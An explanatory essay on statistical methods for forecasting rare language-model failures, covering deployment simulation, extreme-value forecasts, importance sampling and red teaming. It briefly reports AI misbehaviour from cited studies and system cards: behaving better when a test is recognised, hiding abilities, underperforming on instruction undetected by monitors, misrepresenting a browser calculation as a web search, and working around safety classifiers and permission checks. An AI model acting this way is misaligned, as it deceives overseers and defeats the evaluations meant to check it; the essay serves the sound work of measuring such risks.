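OpenAI has tried to bring its tests closer to ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments. To test a new model, they took real conversations with its predecessor, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

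Among the kinds of misbehavior whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those kinds, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. The simulation had much less of an advantage over a simpler forecast, that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer on only 11 of the 20 kinds. Its largest error was on using the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they may be able to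 fix.

A more basic limit is sample size. Their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour is about 0.003%, the rule-of-three figure for 100,000 conversations. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but would happen about 100 times in a billion.

Evaluations should be realistic because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. A GPT-5.2 detector classified at least 98.9% of records from every type of traditional evaluation as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. If a model hides an ability whenever it detects a test, more tests of the same kind add almost no evidence about that ability.

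### Forecasting the riskiest query

A forecaster has to extrapolate to estimate risks too rare to appear in a sample of this size. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst result in up to 90,000 queries from a test of 100 to 1,000 queries.

They started from the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a query produces a particular bad behaviour in one answer. It is a first-try success rate for something the developer does not want. Two queries that both get a safe answer in testing may have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion, and the first is much more worrying. Measuring these probabilities therefore helps developers assess risk even if no test query has caused a failure.

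For each query, they calculated the surprisal, L = −ln p, where p is the elicitation probability, and then a score, ψ = −ln L. Riskier queries have higher scores. They took the ten highest scores in the test and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries above each score:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = b − aψ.

The riskiest of n queries should be at the point where that share is 1/n. Substituting 1/n and solving for the surprisal gives

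surprisal of the riskiest query = constant × n^(−1/a),

so it falls as a power law in the number of queries. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, which shows that the largest values from many different distributions converge to one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assumed the Gumbel form, whose upper tail is exponential.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a surprisal of 10, which means a 0.005% chance of the bad behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a surprisal of 5, or 0.7%. If the surprisal keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the chance rises to 8% for the riskiest of 10,000 and 29% for the riskiest of 100,000. A developer who saw only safe answers in the small test could still expect some query to regularly get a harmful answer after release.

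### Extreme values against the lognormal

Jones and colleagues compared this method with a lognormal forecast, which fitted a normal distribution to the scores of all the test queries. For each of 19 topics, they generated 100,000 queries designed to extract information about dangerous chemical or biological substances, and they tested four versions of Claude models from 2024. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate it from the model's output probabilities without repeated sampling.

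The extreme-value method had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the lognormal. It also underestimated the risk less often, 34% of the time compared with 72%, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

| Test queries | Queries forecast | Error, extreme-value | Error, lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
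| 100 | 50,000 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

*Errors are in orders of magnitude.*

With only 100 test queries, the two methods were about equally bad at these sizes. More test queries helped the extreme-value method but hardly helped the lognormal. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the rest must have been wrong by more than two orders of magnitude on average.

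The gap was wider when Jones and colleagues predicted how often a query would cross a danger threshold that no test query had crossed. The average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude for the extreme-value method and 3.7 for the other method. In a separate experiment on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or resisting shutdown, the extreme-value method did better on individual questions, but the two methods had similar errors on averages over small groups of questions.

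This is good evidence for fitting the extremes instead of the middle of the data, but weak evidence about the shape of the tail. The extreme-value method used the ten highest scores, while the lognormal used all of them, most of which came from queries with hardly any risk. If both curves match the same two upper points in the example above, they stay much closer together:

| Number of queries | Riskiest query: extreme-value line | Riskiest query: lognormal |
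|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 29% | 18% |
| 1 million | 54% | 33% |
| 1 billion | 92% | 70% |

The two forecasts can differ more when even the riskiest query is very unlikely to work. If the surprisals at 100 and 1,000 queries were 40 and 30, the forecasts for 100,000 queries would differ by a factor of about 11. A forecaster could not use extreme value theory to choose between them, because the maxima of normally distributed scores also converge to the Gumbel form. With such scores the convergence is slow, so a straight line overestimates the risk far from the data. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. This would happen if the tail were thinner than the line implies.

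Ten points also give an imprecise estimate, with a standard error of about 32% by the formula that Clauset and colleagues use for tail indices. In the example, a 32% change in the rate at which surprisal falls moves the forecast for 100,000 queries from 29% to as low as 14% or as high as 45%.

The experiments also left out two things that make real use unpredictable, which are changes in the distribution of queries after testing and adversaries who adjust a query after seeing the model's answer. The largest forecasts covered a few hundred thousand queries, whereas a popular model gets billions a day. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but nobody has checked.

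### Getting more out of each sample

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, which is why Jones and colleagues mostly relied on one fixed sentence. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured harmful answers in general by giving five small open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick the models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 18%.

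To avoid taking 10,000 samples, they used *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, sampled that version's answers, and multiplied each harmful answer by

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version).

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to give a particular failing answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average over all sampled answers is an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure rate. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, and it can easily miss a kind of failure that the unsafe version rarely produces.

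Rewording a request, even without adversarial intent, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the chance went from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Testing one wording therefore gives little information about how a model will respond to the same request worded differently.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare events without access to a model's weights. The method works in stages. Each stage takes the most extreme results, for instance the top tenth, and generates similar prompts that produce results at least as extreme. An event that takes four such stages to reach has a probability of about 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce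 extremely long answers.

Answer length suits this approach because it varies by degree. If a dangerous ability appears all at once, the method has no intermediate results to build on, although evaluators might be able to score partial progress, such as the number of steps completed in a cyberattack. Eshra and colleagues also generated their prompts artificially, so they warn that the probabilities do not describe ordinary use.

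Another approach is to change the AI instead of the forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains agents so that an extreme-value forecast based on a few new tasks will accurately predict their worst case on many others.

### More tasks or more attempts?

Evaluators with a limited budget have to choose between testing more tasks and repeating the ones they have. Suppose they can do 1,000 runs, and the model succeeds in 0.5% of runs on average. It might have a 50% chance of success on 1% of tasks and none on the rest, or a 0.5% chance on every task. The table shows the probability that they see no successes.

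| Test | Ability on 1% of tasks | Ability on every task |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks, one attempt each | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 100 tasks, ten attempts each | 37% | 0.7% |
| 10 tasks, 100 attempts each | 90% | 0.7% |

Testing a model on a new random task is always at least as useful for detecting an ability as retrying an old one, because a task the model has already failed is more likely than average to be one it cannot do.

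Repeating a task is still worthwhile when new tasks are expensive to build, as realistic tests of dangerous abilities usually are, or when the danger lies in one particular task that an attacker could try thousands of times. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three answers per prompt, because a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 answers only 92.5% of the time. Three answers are enough to learn how a model usually responds, but would miss a one-in-1,000 response 99.7% of the time.

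The number of attempts needed per task depends on the tail. If first-try success rates follow a power law with an index of 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts only halves the share of tasks on which the model has not yet succeeded, so there is no natural point at which to stop. If they follow a lognormal, each tenfold increase eventually cuts that share by a larger fraction than the last. If the tail is truncated, because the model has either a reasonable chance at a task or none, a modest number of attempts finds nearly everything it can do, and the rest of the budget should go to new tasks.

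Evaluators should also include tasks well beyond the model's 50% time horizon, because agents can complete some tasks many times longer than that. A horizon of a few days therefore does not rule out success on a dangerous project that would take an expert months.

### When to search for the worst case

Instead of sampling at random, evaluators can deliberately search for failures, which the industry calls *red teaming*. They might rewrite a request until it works, or give an agent better tools and more time. A search can find a failure that a random sample would almost never contain. But Eshra and colleagues point out that evaluators can't tell from the search how likely that failure is in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues add that evaluators may find behaviour too rare to matter, or miss a danger by searching in the wrong place.

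Whether to test a random sample or search for the worst case depends on how the harm would arise. The total harm from mistakes that hurt ordinary users depends on how often they happen, so a random sample of real use is the best test for them. If an ability could cause a catastrophe once one determined person found it, its frequency in ordinary use hardly matters, because that person would be searching for it too. Searching is also more valuable when the tail is heavy, because the worst case can then be far more extreme than anything in a sample of practical size.

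A failed search can be strong evidence of safety, but only if the same search would usually have succeeded against a dangerous model. In Kaur's illustrative example, a search finds harmful behaviour in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so one failed search shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. Testing about 4,400 prompts without seeing harm would shift the odds by the same factor towards a harm rate of one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. If the search also finds something in 90% of safe models, a failed search is no evidence of safety. Evaluators could estimate the real percentages by training a dangerous ability into a test model and checking how often their search uncovers it.

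Sampling can also make a search more efficient. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on a cheap model that writes many attacks or an expensive one that writes fewer, better ones. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

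### What AI companies do

A company that gives a model 30 tries at a dangerous task has at least a 95% chance of seeing a success only if the model's success rate is at least 9.5% per try. With five tries, the rate must be at least 45%. Such tests can show that a model has an ability, but a test with no successes is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for how often the model refuses a fixed set of attacks. These intervals cover chance variation among attacks like those in the test, but not attacks that nobody has invented yet. In another test, attackers can adapt to the model's replies, and the model passes only if it resists all n of their attempts. This better matches a real attacker, who can keep trying. The model resisted 99.79% of one type of attack on average, but if every attempt had the same independent 0.21%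 chance of working, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

In a later revision, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI was less careful in its launch announcement, where it reported that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for an earlier model without its production safeguards. The improvement is clearly large, but the uncertainty around the 0% figure depends on the number of cases. If there were 100, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

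Companies rely on judgment when they decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic holds this view "with some uncertainty". It called a separate test of harmful manipulation inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated people.

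Monitoring a model after release, or during a company's own use of it, provides far larger samples than any test. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. An evaluator would need at least 30,000 random samples of the same work to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. But monitoring comes too late to prevent the first failure, so it works better against frequent small harms than against a single catastrophe.

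All of these numbers also depend on the model not hiding what it can do. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on tests, the model could do so without its monitors detecting it. Anthropic tests whether its models can deliberately take an action very rarely. A model that can do this could misbehave too rarely for any sample of practical size to detect.
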